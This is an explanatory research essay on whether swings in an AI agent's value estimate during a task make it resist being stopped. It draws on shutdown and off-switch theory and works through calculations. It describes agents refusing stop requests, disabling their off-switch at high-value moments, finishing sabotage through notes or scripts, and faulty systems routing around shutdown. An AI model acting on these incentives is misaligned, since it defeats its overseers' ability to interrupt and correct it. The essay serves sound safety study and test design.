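# Whether volatile value estimates during a task make agents resist interruption more

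## What is being asked, and what a value estimate is

An AI agent is a program that works on a task over many steps, choosing each action based on the results of earlier ones. A coding agent, for example, is a language model that can read and edit the files in a software project, run the project's tests and read the results. Suppose such an agent is fixing a bug in a run that would take 50 steps if uninterrupted, and at step 30 its supervisor sends the message "stop now". Suppose this happens in two separate runs, one in which the tests have just begun to pass and one in which they were passing until the latest edit broke them.

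The message, the step number and the supervisor's authority are the same in both runs, but the runs differ in how the task seems likely to turn out. An agent may keep a running estimate of this, which may rise and fall as it works. The question is whether an agent resists being stopped more when the estimate is unusually high or unusually low, and whether large swings add to the resistance. If either is true, a safety test that sends stop requests only when the estimate is steady and near its usual level will make an agent look more obedient than it is.

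### Value and surprise

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, a number it receives after each action. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents small grid worlds for testing safety problems, in which an agent gains 50 for reaching a goal square and loses 1 for each step. For the coding agent, a natural reward would be 1 if the bug is fixed at the end and 0 otherwise. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation, and a trajectory is the recorded sequence of its observations and actions during a task.

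The value of a situation s is the total reward the agent can expect from that point on if it keeps following its policy:

V(s) = E[ r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + … | start in s, follow the policy ]

Many versions shrink later rewards by a discount factor, which we can ignore here. When the only reward is a 1 for success, V(s) is the probability of success. A value estimate is the agent's prediction of V(s) at a given moment, and it can be wrong.

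Value depends on both the state of the work and the agent doing it. A half-finished repair might have a value of 0.9 if a strong model is working on it and 0.2 if a weak one is. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 to judge partial solutions written by a much smaller model. GPT-5 judged them poorly unless it had enough information about that model.

When something happens that changes the outlook, the estimate moves. The temporal-difference (TD) error measures the move. It is the reward just received plus the new estimate, minus the old one:

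δ = r + V(s′) − V(s)

The coding agent's value estimate might be 0.5 after it reads the bug report, 0.8 when it finds the faulty function, 0.3 when its first edit breaks other tests, and 0.9 when a second edit makes them all pass. No reward arrives along the way, so the TD errors are +0.3, −0.5 and +0.6. If the run then succeeds, the reward of 1 produces a last error of +0.1. The four errors add up to 0.5, which is the gap between the outcome (1) and the first estimate (0.5). The sum always equals this gap, however much the estimate swings in between, so the size of the swings can't be inferred from the first estimate and the outcome.

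Real agents produce sequences like this. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, had web-research agents state their confidence at every step. One agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence went 70, 65, 60, 55, 85, 90, 95%. Read as value estimates, these numbers show three small disappointments, a 30-point jump when the agent opened the page on the right man, and two small rises.

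### Level, jump and volatility

Someone who asks whether "volatile value estimates" make agents harder to stop may be asking about any of three effects. The first is the effect of the estimate's level, meaning how good the prospects look when the request to stop arrives. The second is the effect of a recent jump or fall, whatever level it leads to. The third is the effect of volatility, meaning how much the estimate has moved up and down over the whole task, with the level held fixed. The four invented runs below show how these differ. "Total movement" is the sum of the sizes of all the changes, which is one simple measure of volatility among several.

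| Run | Value estimates | Level at the stop request | Latest change | Total movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging | 0.5, 0.8, 0.3, 0.9 | 0.9 | +0.6 | 1.4 |
| Swinging, but lower | 0.3, 0.6, 0.1, 0.7 | 0.7 | +0.6 | 1.4 |
| Flat, then a jump | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.9 | 0.9 | +0.6 | 0.6 |
| Climbing | 0.3, 0.6, 0.85, 0.9 | 0.9 | +0.05 | 0.6 |

If the agent resists more in the swinging run than in the lower swinging run, the level matters. If it resists more after a flat stretch and a jump than after a climb, that would suggest the jump matters. Only the comparison between the swinging run and the flat run with a late jump isolates volatility, because those two runs have the same level and the same latest change. Most natural comparisons mix level, latest change and volatility. The two runs at the start do this, because where the tests have just passed, the estimate is probably high and has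 also just risen.

Volatility is also distinct from uncertainty. If a task's outcome depends on a coin toss at the end, the agent's estimate can stay at 0.5 until the toss, so it has no volatility even though the outcome is as uncertain as possible. An agent's preference for continuing should depend on the gap between the estimated value of continuing and the estimated value of being stopped, so a high estimate alone does not favour continuing.

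### What counts as resistance

An interruption is any outside request or action that halts an agent before its task is finished. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong describe a human operator pressing a "big red button" to stop a harmful sequence of actions and lead the agent into a safer situation. Shutdown is the strongest form of interruption, but Leike and colleagues point out that the same problem arises with any mechanism for overriding what an agent does.

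Resistance comes in two forms. Non-compliance is continuing, delaying or refusing after a stop request has arrived. Preventive resistance is acting beforehand so that the request never arrives or cannot work. Orseau and Armstrong give an example of preventive resistance in which an agent that expects reward from a sequence of actions may learn to disable the button that would interrupt it, according to the abstract in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016). Leike and colleagues turned this into a grid world. The agent's route to the goal runs through a square that freezes it half the time, and a button off the direct path switches the freezing off. An agent that takes the detour to press the button is resisting preventively.

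Non-compliance and preventive resistance need separate tests. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) insert stop requests into recorded tasks. They note that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking for a shutdown would count as fully compliant in their results. The relevant value estimate for non-compliance is the one the agent has when the request arrives, while preventive resistance would depend on an earlier estimate, perhaps from a time when nobody was measuring anything.

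An agent may appear non-compliant because it failed to notice a stop request or to recognise it as one. When Biyani and colleagues sent requests as plain text, with no way for the agent to check the sender, they counted 502 non-compliant responses. In 385 of them, the agent continued the task without registering a delay or refusal, which is equally consistent with ignoring the request deliberately and with overlooking it. This ambiguity matters here because oversights may not be evenly spread. For example, a broken test suite can print pages of error messages, which make a one-line request easier to miss. An agent might therefore seem more resistant just after its prospects fell, when it was only more likely to miss the request.

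### Where the estimate is to be found

In many classical reinforcement learning systems, the value estimate is easy to find. Alongside the part that chooses actions, these systems have a critic, a part trained to output value estimates. An experimenter can read the critic's estimate at step 30 and compare it with the one at step 29.

Language model agents usually run without a critic, the model that produces value estimates. An older training method for language models, proximal policy optimization (PPO), does train one, but Shan and colleagues report that developers now often avoid it because accurate critics are hard and expensive to train at this scale. In their trials, critics with the standard design got no more accurate as they grew from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same criticisms and adds that a separate critic doubles memory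 use. The popular replacement, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt the same prompt several times and scores each attempt against the group's average. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) cites work showing that this procedure implicitly computes something like a value, but that result is about the training calculation and doesn't imply that the trained agent keeps a running estimate while it works.

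So an experimenter has to infer the estimate, and there are three main ways. One is to use the agent's behaviour, most simply by asking it how likely it is to succeed. The answers are easy to collect but can be badly wrong. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), frontier models judged finished software repairs by agents running on the same model. GPT-5.2-Codex estimated a 73% chance of success on average, but the true rate was 35%.

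Another way to estimate value is to copy the agent's situation at step 30, let it continue from there many times, and count the successes. Shan and colleagues use this as their ground truth. It measures the agent's actual chance of success, which may differ from the agent's own estimate, if it has one. It is also poor at detecting small changes. With 20 continuations per step and a true success rate of one half, chance alone produces apparent changes of about 0.16 from one step to the next. For a real change of 0.05 to be two standard errors from zero, each of the two steps needs about 800 continuations. He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, ran into this problem when they repeatedly resumed coding agents from recorded points in 499 episodes of searching for the files that needed repair. They found the effects of individual steps too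 weak to measure reliably with any feasible amount of sampling. This is a particular problem for measuring volatility, because sampling noise looks just like it.

The remaining option is to look inside the network with a probe, a small model trained to read a quantity from another network's internal activations. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) found that probes predicted the success of coding agents better than the agents' output probabilities did. However, even a good probe doesn't show whether the agent uses the information when it chooses what to do.

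### Position, progress and expected success

Value estimates are hard to obtain, and how far along the agent is makes an ambiguous substitute, because it can mean the agent's position in the trajectory, the share of the work it has completed, or its chance of success. In both of the opening runs, the agent's position is 30/50, or 0.6, and the amount of work done may also be about the same, with most of the repair written, but the chance of success differs. Biyani and colleagues define the position at which they insert a request as progress through the recorded conversation, and they state that it measures neither elapsed time nor work completed. The agent also cannot see this number, since at step 30 it has no way of knowing that the recording ends at step 50.

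An agent's stated confidence can change over a run for reasons that have little to do with whether the run succeeds. Kaddour and colleagues collected estimates a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each run. Claude Opus 4.5's estimates averaged 0.58, 0.37 and 0.17 at those points, and those of GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro also declined. The decline was almost the same in runs that later succeeded as in runs that failed. If such an agent resisted interruption more later in a run, it would be equally true that it resisted more when its stated confidence was low and that it resisted more when it was nearly done.

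In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) points out that a confidence score can rank steps correctly because the attempt is going well, but also just because the task is easy or the episode is near its end. Hathidara trained a small language model agent to state its confidence more accurately in three simulated environments, and scored it on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of successes from failures. The agent scored 0.68, 0.72 and 0.85. A crude predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output scored 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80, beating the agent in two of the three environments. The trained agent was also much worse at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task than at telling easy tasks from hard ones. Task difficulty is settled before the first step, so swings during a run have to come from how the attempt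 is going, which the agent's confidence captured least well.

There is also no fixed way to convert position into expected success. *Divergent Paths* (2026) notes that the decisive action or observation comes at different stages in different tasks. Its predictor, which reads unfinished trajectories, could predict many outcomes early in the task on two benchmarks but did little better than chance on a third, which consists of simulated medical consultations. In the web research that Li and colleagues studied, agents often abandoned one line of search for another. No confidence measure rose above 0.60 on the same scale at the halfway point, and stated confidence reached 0.85 only at the last step.

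For a broken test to lead an agent to refuse a stop request, the test must change the agent's real prospects, something in the agent must register the change, and that something must affect how the agent responds when told to stop. Existing evidence mostly covers these steps separately. Kaddour, Li and Hathidara, with their colleagues, estimated success at many points in a run but did not test whether the agent would obey a stop request at those points. Biyani and colleagues recorded the request, the response and the position in the run, but position can't substitute for the missing estimate of success. Combining such results into one account is an inference, and the account would fail if any step did not hold.

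## What theory predicts when the estimate is high or low

Suppose that an agent has a value estimate and acts on it. A short calculation then shows when it should resist a stop request. If the agent complies, it can expect whatever reward follows an interruption, V(stopped). If it resists, it can expect the reward from carrying on, V(continue), minus the cost of resisting in time, effort or penalties, c. An agent that maximises expected reward therefore resists when

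V(continue) − V(stopped) > c

The left-hand side is the value gap. Suppose the coding agent earns 1 for fixing the bug and nothing if its supervisor stops it early. When its chance of success is 0.9, the gap is 0.9, and the agent should resist if the cost of resisting, c, is less than 0.9. After an edit that cuts its chance of success to 0.3, it should resist only if c is below 0.3. If an attempt to resist works only with probability p, the agent should compare c with p times the gap. With a gap of 0.9 and a one-in-ten chance of evading the interruption, it should resist only if c is below 0.09.

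Leike and colleagues make this argument informally. They point out that if shutdown means a return of 0, an agent can do better by preventing or causing shutdown unless its expected future reward is exactly zero. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proves a formal version as part of a wider result about agents with incomplete knowledge of their situation. One of the agent's actions, OFF, leads to a permanent state with no reward, so its value is 0. If any other action has an expected value above 0, the optimal agent does not choose OFF. The proof does not assume a drive to survive. The agent's choice depends only on the average reward over its beliefs, so it is the same for a certain reward of 0.5 as for a fair coin toss between rewards of 0 and 1.

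A positive gap doesn't guarantee resistance in a real system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states the same inequality and adds that the system would also need actions that can affect the interruption and a policy that uses them. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, concedes that nothing in the transformer, the network design behind current language models, obviously corresponds to a rule such as maximising expected utility. Experiments therefore have to test whether the inequality predicts how a language model agent behaves.

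### Why the gap matters and the level does not

A high estimate gives no extra reason to resist if the value of being stopped is equally high. Suppose the supervisor will grade the coding agent on whatever code exists when it stops. Once the tests pass, the code might be worth 0.85 as it stands and 0.9 after some tidying, so the agent would lose 0.05 if interrupted. Earlier, with the repair half written, the code might have been worth 0 as it stood and 0.3 in expectation if the agent carried on. The agent would then have lost 0.3 if interrupted, six times as much, even though its estimate was lower.

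The level also depends on an arbitrary choice of where zero sits on the reward scale. If an agent has 20 steps left and earns 0.5 per step, continuing is worth 10. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes continuing worth −10. This would not change which actions were best if all runs lasted equally long, but if a stopped agent still gets 0, continuing goes from 10 better than stopping to 10 worse. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) prove an extreme version of this for an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works. They define death as receiving no further observations and taking no further actions, and show that such an agent behaves as if death carried a reward of 0. The agent avoids certain death when rewards are never negative, and seeks it when rewards are all negative and an available action leads there.

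Ordinary reinforcement learning can also bias agents towards or against stopping. According to *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023), standard practice is to treat the value after an episode ends as zero, which underrates stopping when all rewards are positive and overrates it when all are negative. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) describes how this makes agents that learn by imitation prolong episodes when rewards are positive and end them as soon as possible when rewards are negative. *DERAIL* (2020) includes a test for this bias in which the agent can alternate between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state that ends the episode early. Every step earns +1 in one version of the test and −1 in the other. An algorithm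 with a built-in bias towards ending early does well in the −1 version and badly in the +1 version.

The theory depends on the gap between V(continue) and the value the agent places on being stopped, so an experimenter who measures only V(continue) has half of what it requires. V(continue) equals the gap only when the agent values being stopped at 0. That is a natural assumption for a task that gives reward only on completion, but nobody knows what value, if any, most language model agents place on being stopped.

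### From a threshold to a probability

The inequality predicts a sudden switch from full compliance to full resistance. Real agents vary from run to run, so a graded version is more useful:

P(resist) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(gap − c)/τ))

The number τ (tau) sets how sharply behaviour changes around the threshold. As τ approaches 0, the formula turns back into the sudden switch, and as τ grows, the probability approaches one half whatever the gap. One way to derive the formula is to add random noise from a logistic (bell-shaped) distribution to the gap and have the agent resist whenever the total exceeds c. On that reading, τ measures the effect of everything besides the gap and c that affects the decision from run to run, including the randomness in a language model's choice of words.

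The curve is a modelling assumption, and theory does not require agents to follow it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses the same curve to model a human who sometimes makes the wrong decision about an off switch. The table instead applies it to an agent with a 0.2 penalty for resisting.

| Value gap | P(resist) when τ = 0.1 | P(resist) when τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
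| 0 | 12% | 40% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 73% | 55% |
| 0.9 | 99.9% | 80% |

With τ at 0.1, raising the gap from 0 to 0.3 increases the chance of resistance by 61 percentage points. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.9 is twice as large a change but adds only 27 points. A change of the same size in the estimate can have a large effect or almost none, depending on how close the agent already is to its threshold.

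A study in which an agent always complies can't show that the agent's estimate has no influence. Suppose training has given an agent a strong aversion to disobeying, equivalent to a penalty of 2 for resisting. With a gap of 0.9 and τ at 0.1, the agent would resist about once in 60,000 attempts. Cutting the gap to 0.3 would make resistance rarer still, but no feasible experiment would detect the difference.

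### What a low estimate should do

If success is worth 1 and failure and interruption are both worth 0, the gap between the value of continuing and the value of being stopped is close to zero when a task is nearly hopeless. The agent should then be almost indifferent to a stop request, and even a small penalty for resisting should make it comply. This prediction assumes that the agent values being stopped the same as failing.

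A low estimate makes the agent seek shutdown if continuing has negative expected value and stopping ends the losses. Suppose each further step reduces the coding agent's reward by 0.01, 20 steps remain, and its chance of success has fallen to 10%. Continuing is then worth 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, so the agent does better by stopping. It might welcome a stop request, or give its supervisor a reason to send one. Provoking a stop request would also be a failure, because a supervisor usually wants an agent that neither avoids nor provokes interruptions.

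Theory predicts more resistance at a low estimate only under a further assumption, such as that the agent counts being stopped as worse than failing. This is true in the off-switch gridworld, where a frozen agent keeps losing 1 per step until the episode ends. With 90 steps left, being stopped is worth −90, while an agent that can reach the goal in ten steps expects 50 − 10 = 40, a gap of 130. If the goal gave no reward, continuing would be worth −10, but the gap would still be 80, so the agent would still have a strong reason to avoid interruption. A language model agent might end up in a similar position if its training penalised unfinished tasks more heavily than wrong answers.

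The other possibility is that the agent gambles to recover. This prediction requires an agent that is willing to take risks to escape a loss, as some human gamblers are. Poor prospects don't make an expected-reward maximiser gamble, because its estimate already includes the chance of a recovery. Suppose an agent is 10 points down. Stopping would lock in the loss, while carrying on offers a 20% chance of getting back to zero and an 80% chance of ending 13 points down. Carrying on averages −10.4, so an expected-reward maximiser accepts the stop. If the agent instead weighs each loss by its square root, so that each additional point lost matters less, stopping counts as −3.16 and carrying on as −2.88, and the agent carries on.

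Under the simplest assumptions, resistance rises steadily with the agent's value estimate. If the agent resists more at both high and low estimates than at middling ones, that would be evidence that it treats interruption as worse than failure or takes risks to escape losses.

### Thornley's theorem and a reply

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, reaches a similar conclusion from an agent's preferences alone, without assigning numbers to outcomes. The agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to cause a press. Its choice affects only the probability of a press. Thornley proves that the agent will reliably try to prevent the press if it prefers the unpressed outcome, and to cause the press if it prefers the pressed outcome.

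The theorem has six conditions. The agent's preferences must be transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C) and must not depend on which other options are available. The agent must think at least one step ahead. It must prefer a higher chance of an outcome it prefers, and must not mind if probability moves between outcomes it ranks equally. Finally, it must have no preference about tampering with the button itself, only about what follows.

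In the graded formula, this is the case where c and τ are both zero. Such an agent would try to prevent shutdown just as reliably with a gap of 0.3 as with a gap of 0.9. A change in its estimate would matter only if it changed the sign of the gap.

Thornley's second theorem suggests that the gap will rarely be exactly zero. Suppose an agent discovers facts and, among runs of the same length, prefers those that yield more. If short and long runs can each yield 0 to 5 facts, there are 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long run. An agent that can rank every pair of outcomes, ties included, can be indifferent in at most 6 of these pairs, so it prefers one run to the other in at least 30.

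A third theorem concerns how much an agent will give up to avoid shutdown. Suppose the agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, which seems a modest amount of patience. Thornley shows that it will then give up the 50 facts if that prevents a shutdown and secures the 101. More patient agents will give up more. This leads Thornley to a warning about high estimates. Developers might train an agent to be averse to tampering with its button, strongly enough for every situation in training. In use, the agent might come across a chance to achieve its goals to an unprecedented extent, and the aversion might no longer be enough to stop it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves Thornley's results again in a different framework, assuming that preferences about shutdown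 are independent of preferences about the task.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) accepts the proof of the first theorem but disputes how much alarm it justifies. The main objection is that the theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. A dog may prefer to eat something foul, and still prefer to drop it when its owner says so. A request to stop changes an agent's situation in two ways. It is evidence that carrying on may turn out badly, which lowers the value of continuing. It also means that resisting would now involve disobeying someone, which matters to an agent that cares about people's wishes. The condition about tampering then fails.

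Thorstad disputes the claim that agents will resist shutdown even when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. Thorstad also grants that Thornley's model may fit agents that have a task to complete and no instruction to honour shutdown requests, a case closer to an ordinary interruption. The objection is stronger against predictions of non-compliance than against predictions of preventive resistance, because an agent that disables its shutdown button in advance has not yet received a request that could give it new evidence.

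Other theorems are meant to show that the gap will usually be positive. As Thorstad recounts, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that performs optimally in training. They then construct new situations in which most of those functions favour staying on. Thorstad replies that trained agents generalise from experience, so a model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects similarly to earlier theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues, arguing that an agent's behaviour under most rearrangements of its value function reveals little about its behaviour under the one it has. These objections do not affect the inequality, but they weaken the case for assuming that the gap is large and positive without measuring it.

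### When a stop request carries information

Thorstad's point that a request is evidence comes from an older model, the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. In the game, a robot's only goal is to do what is best for a human. It is considering an action whose value to the human, U, it doesn't know. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to let it proceed or switch it off.

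If the human approves the action exactly when U is positive, waiting yields U or 0, whichever is larger. Without the human, the robot has to choose on the basis of its average expectation. Its incentive to defer is the difference:

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

Neth illustrates this with an assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its user, Alice. It believes the booking is worth between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking outright is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, Alice will agree with probability 0.6, and the booking will then be worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18 and Δ is 8. If the range is −10 to 90 instead, booking outright is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so Δ is only 0.5. The assistant has little incentive to ask because it is already 90% sure that Alice will agree.

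For a bell-shaped (Gaussian) belief with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the incentive is

Δ = σ φ(μ/σ) − |μ| Φ(−|μ|/σ)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area to the left of it. The table below gives some values. The fourth column adds a simple form of human error, in which the human gives the wrong answer with a fixed probability. It shows the error rate at which the robot no longer gains by waiting.

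| Mean of U | Standard deviation | Δ | Error rate that cancels Δ | What the robot does above that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 0.0085 | 0.4% | Switches itself off |
| −1 | 1 | 0.083 | 7% | Switches itself off |
| 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 50% | Is indifferent between acting and switching off |
| 1 | 1 | 0.083 | 7% | Bypasses the human |
| 2 | 1 | 0.0085 | 0.4% | Bypasses the human |
| 1 | 2 | 0.40 | 22% | Bypasses the human |

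The robot's incentive to defer, Δ, shrinks when its estimate is very low or very high. If the estimate is very low, a robot that stops deferring switches itself off, so no one needs to interrupt it. If the estimate is very high, it goes ahead without permission. With a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, the robot does better to bypass the human if the human gives one wrong answer in 200, or if waiting reduces the payoff by more than 0.0085. If the human is perfectly rational and waiting doesn't reduce the payoff, Δ is never negative, so a high estimate alone never gives the robot a reason to disable its switch.

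Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reach the same qualitative conclusion with a more forgiving model of human error, in which mistakes are common only when little is at stake. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car should not give the toddler an off switch, because it is nearly certain what it should do and the toddler's judgement is poor. Another paper, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), finds that deference depends on how confident the agent is in its own decision and in the human's.

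Greater uncertainty makes the robot more deferential. Doubling the standard deviation at a mean of 1 raises Δ from 0.083 to 0.40. In Nayebi's result only the average matters, but here the spread matters too because the robot can learn from the human's answer. If the human pressed the switch at random, waiting would never be better than the best choice between acting and switching off.

The uncertainty in the game is about U, the action's worth to the human, which is distinct from the chance that the task will succeed. A coding agent might be 95% sure that its repair will pass the tests but not know whether its supervisor still wants the repair. Uncertainty about the tests would encourage deference only if the supervisor knew something about them that the agent did not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the game to cases in which the human and the AI each see only part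 of the situation. An AI that observes everything the human observes has no incentive to defer. Giving the human more information can even reduce the AI's incentive to wait.

### When the agent's model of people is wrong

Deference in the off-switch game depends on the robot's ability to learn from the human's answer, and Neth describes two ways this can fail. The robot may not value learning, for example because it gives extra weight to the worst case and so to the risk of misleading evidence. The answer may also be garbled when it reaches the robot. In the second hotel example, where asking is worth 40.5 and booking without asking is worth 40, mishearing Alice's answer one time in 80 is enough to make asking the worse choice.

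*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) raises a more basic problem. In CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning), the framework behind the off-switch game, an AI system learns what a person wants from the person's behaviour. In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1 to the human and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is either 0 or 1. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. The human knows θ, but the AI system considers the two values equally likely. In 10% of cases, a programming error flips a sign, and the system believes that the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54.

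The faulty system takes the risky action whatever the human recommends, because under its formula both possible values exceed 1. Letting the human instruct it to shut down doesn't help, because the system expects at least 2 from continuing and 0 from shutting down, whatever it learns about θ. It is very uncertain about the size of the reward but gives no probability to values below zero, so E[max(U, 0)] equals E[U] and Δ is zero. Uncertainty makes an agent defer only if the agent thinks stopping might be better.

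In 5% of cases, the system has the fault and θ is 1, and the human then loses 50. That makes the expected result negative for any strategy the human could follow. The off-switch theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes the robot's beliefs about the human's preferences are correct. Carey argues that a shutdown button is needed most when that assumption fails.

Carey also considers a system with a hard-coded rule to shut down on instruction. The rule works when the system cannot get around it, and the human's expected reward is then 0.9. When Carey adds a route that avoids the only state where the shutdown instruction is available, the faulty system takes that route.

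## What theory predicts when the estimate swings

The calculations so far use the agent's value estimate at the moment a stop request arrives. That estimate changes during a task, so the request may arrive when it is high or low. This section uses the graded formula for resistance to derive the effect of these changes, holding the average value gap fixed and letting the gap vary around it. The numbers are invented and don't come from an experiment.

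Suppose success is worth 1 to the coding agent, being stopped is worth 0, and resisting carries a penalty of 0.8. With the estimate steady at 0.5, the net gap (the gap minus the penalty) is −0.3. If τ is 0.1, the agent resists 4.7% of stop requests. Now suppose the estimate alternates between 0.7 and 0.3. The average is still 0.5, but the net gap alternates between −0.1 and −0.5. The agent resists 26.9% of the requests that arrive at high points and 0.7% of those that arrive at low points. If requests are equally likely at either, it resists 13.8% overall, almost three times the rate with a steady estimate.

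The increase occurs because the curve bends upwards below the threshold. Raising the gap by 0.2 adds 22 percentage points of resistance, while lowering it by 0.2 removes only 4. Above the threshold the curve bends downwards. If the penalty for resisting is only 0.2, the same estimates give an average net gap of +0.3, and the swings reduce resistance from 95.3% to 86.2%. Volatility therefore raises resistance in an agent that normally complies and lowers it in one that normally resists.

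| Size of swing around the average | Average net gap −0.3 | Average net gap 0 | Average net gap +0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 50% | 95.3% |
| ±0.05 | 5.3% | 50% | 94.7% |
| ±0.1 | 6.9% | 50% | 93.1% |
| ±0.2 | 13.8% | 50% | 86.2% |
| ±0.5 | 44.1% | 50% | 55.9% |

While swings are small, doubling their size roughly quadruples the effect. Larger swings push resistance towards 50% from either side.

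The size of the effect depends on τ. With τ at 0.5, swings of ±0.2 around −0.3 raise resistance only from 35.4% to 36.0%, because the curve is nearly straight over that range. With τ close to 0, the swings have no effect, because neither −0.1 nor −0.5 crosses the threshold.

Lopsided swings can reverse the result, so that an agent that normally complies resists less. Suppose resisting carries a penalty of 0.2, and the estimate is 0 at nine moments out of ten and 1 at the other. The average net gap is −0.1, so this agent normally complies. It resists 20.7% of requests, compared with 26.9% if its estimate were steady at 0.1. The rare peak is so far above the threshold that most of its height adds almost nothing to the chance of resisting.

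In all these cases, swings matter only because they change the estimate at the time of the request. The formula doesn't include earlier estimates, so it predicts equal resistance from an agent whose estimate swung up and down before reaching 0.9 and one whose estimate stayed at 0.3 and then jumped to 0.9. If an experiment found a difference between the two, something else would have to explain it, such as surprise changing how much the agent loses by resisting.

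### When one high point is enough

Preventive resistance works differently. If an agent disables its off-switch when its value estimate is high, its supervisor can't use the switch later, even if the estimate has fallen by then.

Suppose the net gap is above zero at 5% of moments, and the agent resists at exactly those moments. A stop request sent at a random time then meets resistance 5% of the time. But if the agent can disable the switch in a single step, it needs only one such moment, and its chance of getting at least one in 20 independent moments is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The convexity result also stops being reassuring about resistant agents. Swings may reduce such an agent's chance of resisting at any given moment from 95% to 86%, but over 20 moments it is almost certain to resist at least once either way.

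Forecasts of rare language model failures use the same arithmetic. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies it to the chance that at least one of n queries carries a risk above some threshold. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) covers tests that contain no such query. It uses sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict how often queries above the threshold will appear later. One of the two forecasting methods it compares moderately underestimated the extreme end of the distribution, so it severely underestimated how often the behaviour would occur. A test that stops each run at one random moment could likewise miss the few moments that matter most for preventive resistance.

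The 64% figure depends heavily on the estimates at the 20 moments being independent. If the estimate moves slowly, changing only every five moments, it has four chances to exceed the threshold and the figure drops to 19%. If the estimate differs between runs but never changes within one, the figure is 5%. If exactly one moment in every run is above the threshold, it is 100%. In each of these cases, 5% of all moments across runs are above the threshold.

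Correlation between moments helps the agent when sabotage takes several steps. Suppose disabling the switch takes three consecutive steps and the agent reconsiders at each one. The chance of three high points in a row is about 0.2% with independent moments, but 19% with blocks of five. If the agent instead decides at a high point and then carries on regardless, it needs only one high point with two steps left to finish the job. The chance of that is 60% even with independent moments. Its decision might last because it wrote the plan in a notes file or started a script that finishes the job without it.

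### How much movement exact estimates allow

An estimate has to jump around a lot to produce twenty independent moments, and an accurate estimate can't do this for long. If a task's only reward is a 1 for success and the agent's policy stays fixed, an exact value estimate is the probability of success given everything observed so far. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) shows that this probability is also the running forecast with the smallest expected squared error.

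If an exact estimate is 0.5 now, its expected value at the next step must also be 0.5. If the agent had reason to expect 0.6, the correct estimate would already be 0.6. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

The property limits how much the estimate can move. The outcome R minus the first estimate V₀ equals the sum of all the changes. Square both sides and average over many runs. The products of different changes average to zero, because earlier changes can't predict the direction of later ones. What remains is

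E[ (ΔV₁)² + (ΔV₂)² + … ] = Var(R) = V₀(1 − V₀)

The squared changes in the estimate therefore add up to 0.25 on average for a task that starts at 0.5, and to 0.09 for one that starts at 0.9, whether the task takes 5 steps or 500. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When to Stop Penalizing Actions?*, prove that the rule also holds from any later point in a run. If the current estimate is V, the remaining squared changes add up to V(1 − V) on average.

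Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, give an example with two coin tosses. An observer who wants two heads starts with an estimate of 25%. If the first toss is tails, the estimate drops to 0 and the squared movement is 1/16. If it is heads, the estimate rises to 50% and then moves to 0 or 100%, and the squared movements add up to 5/16. The average is 3/16, which equals 1/4 × 3/4.

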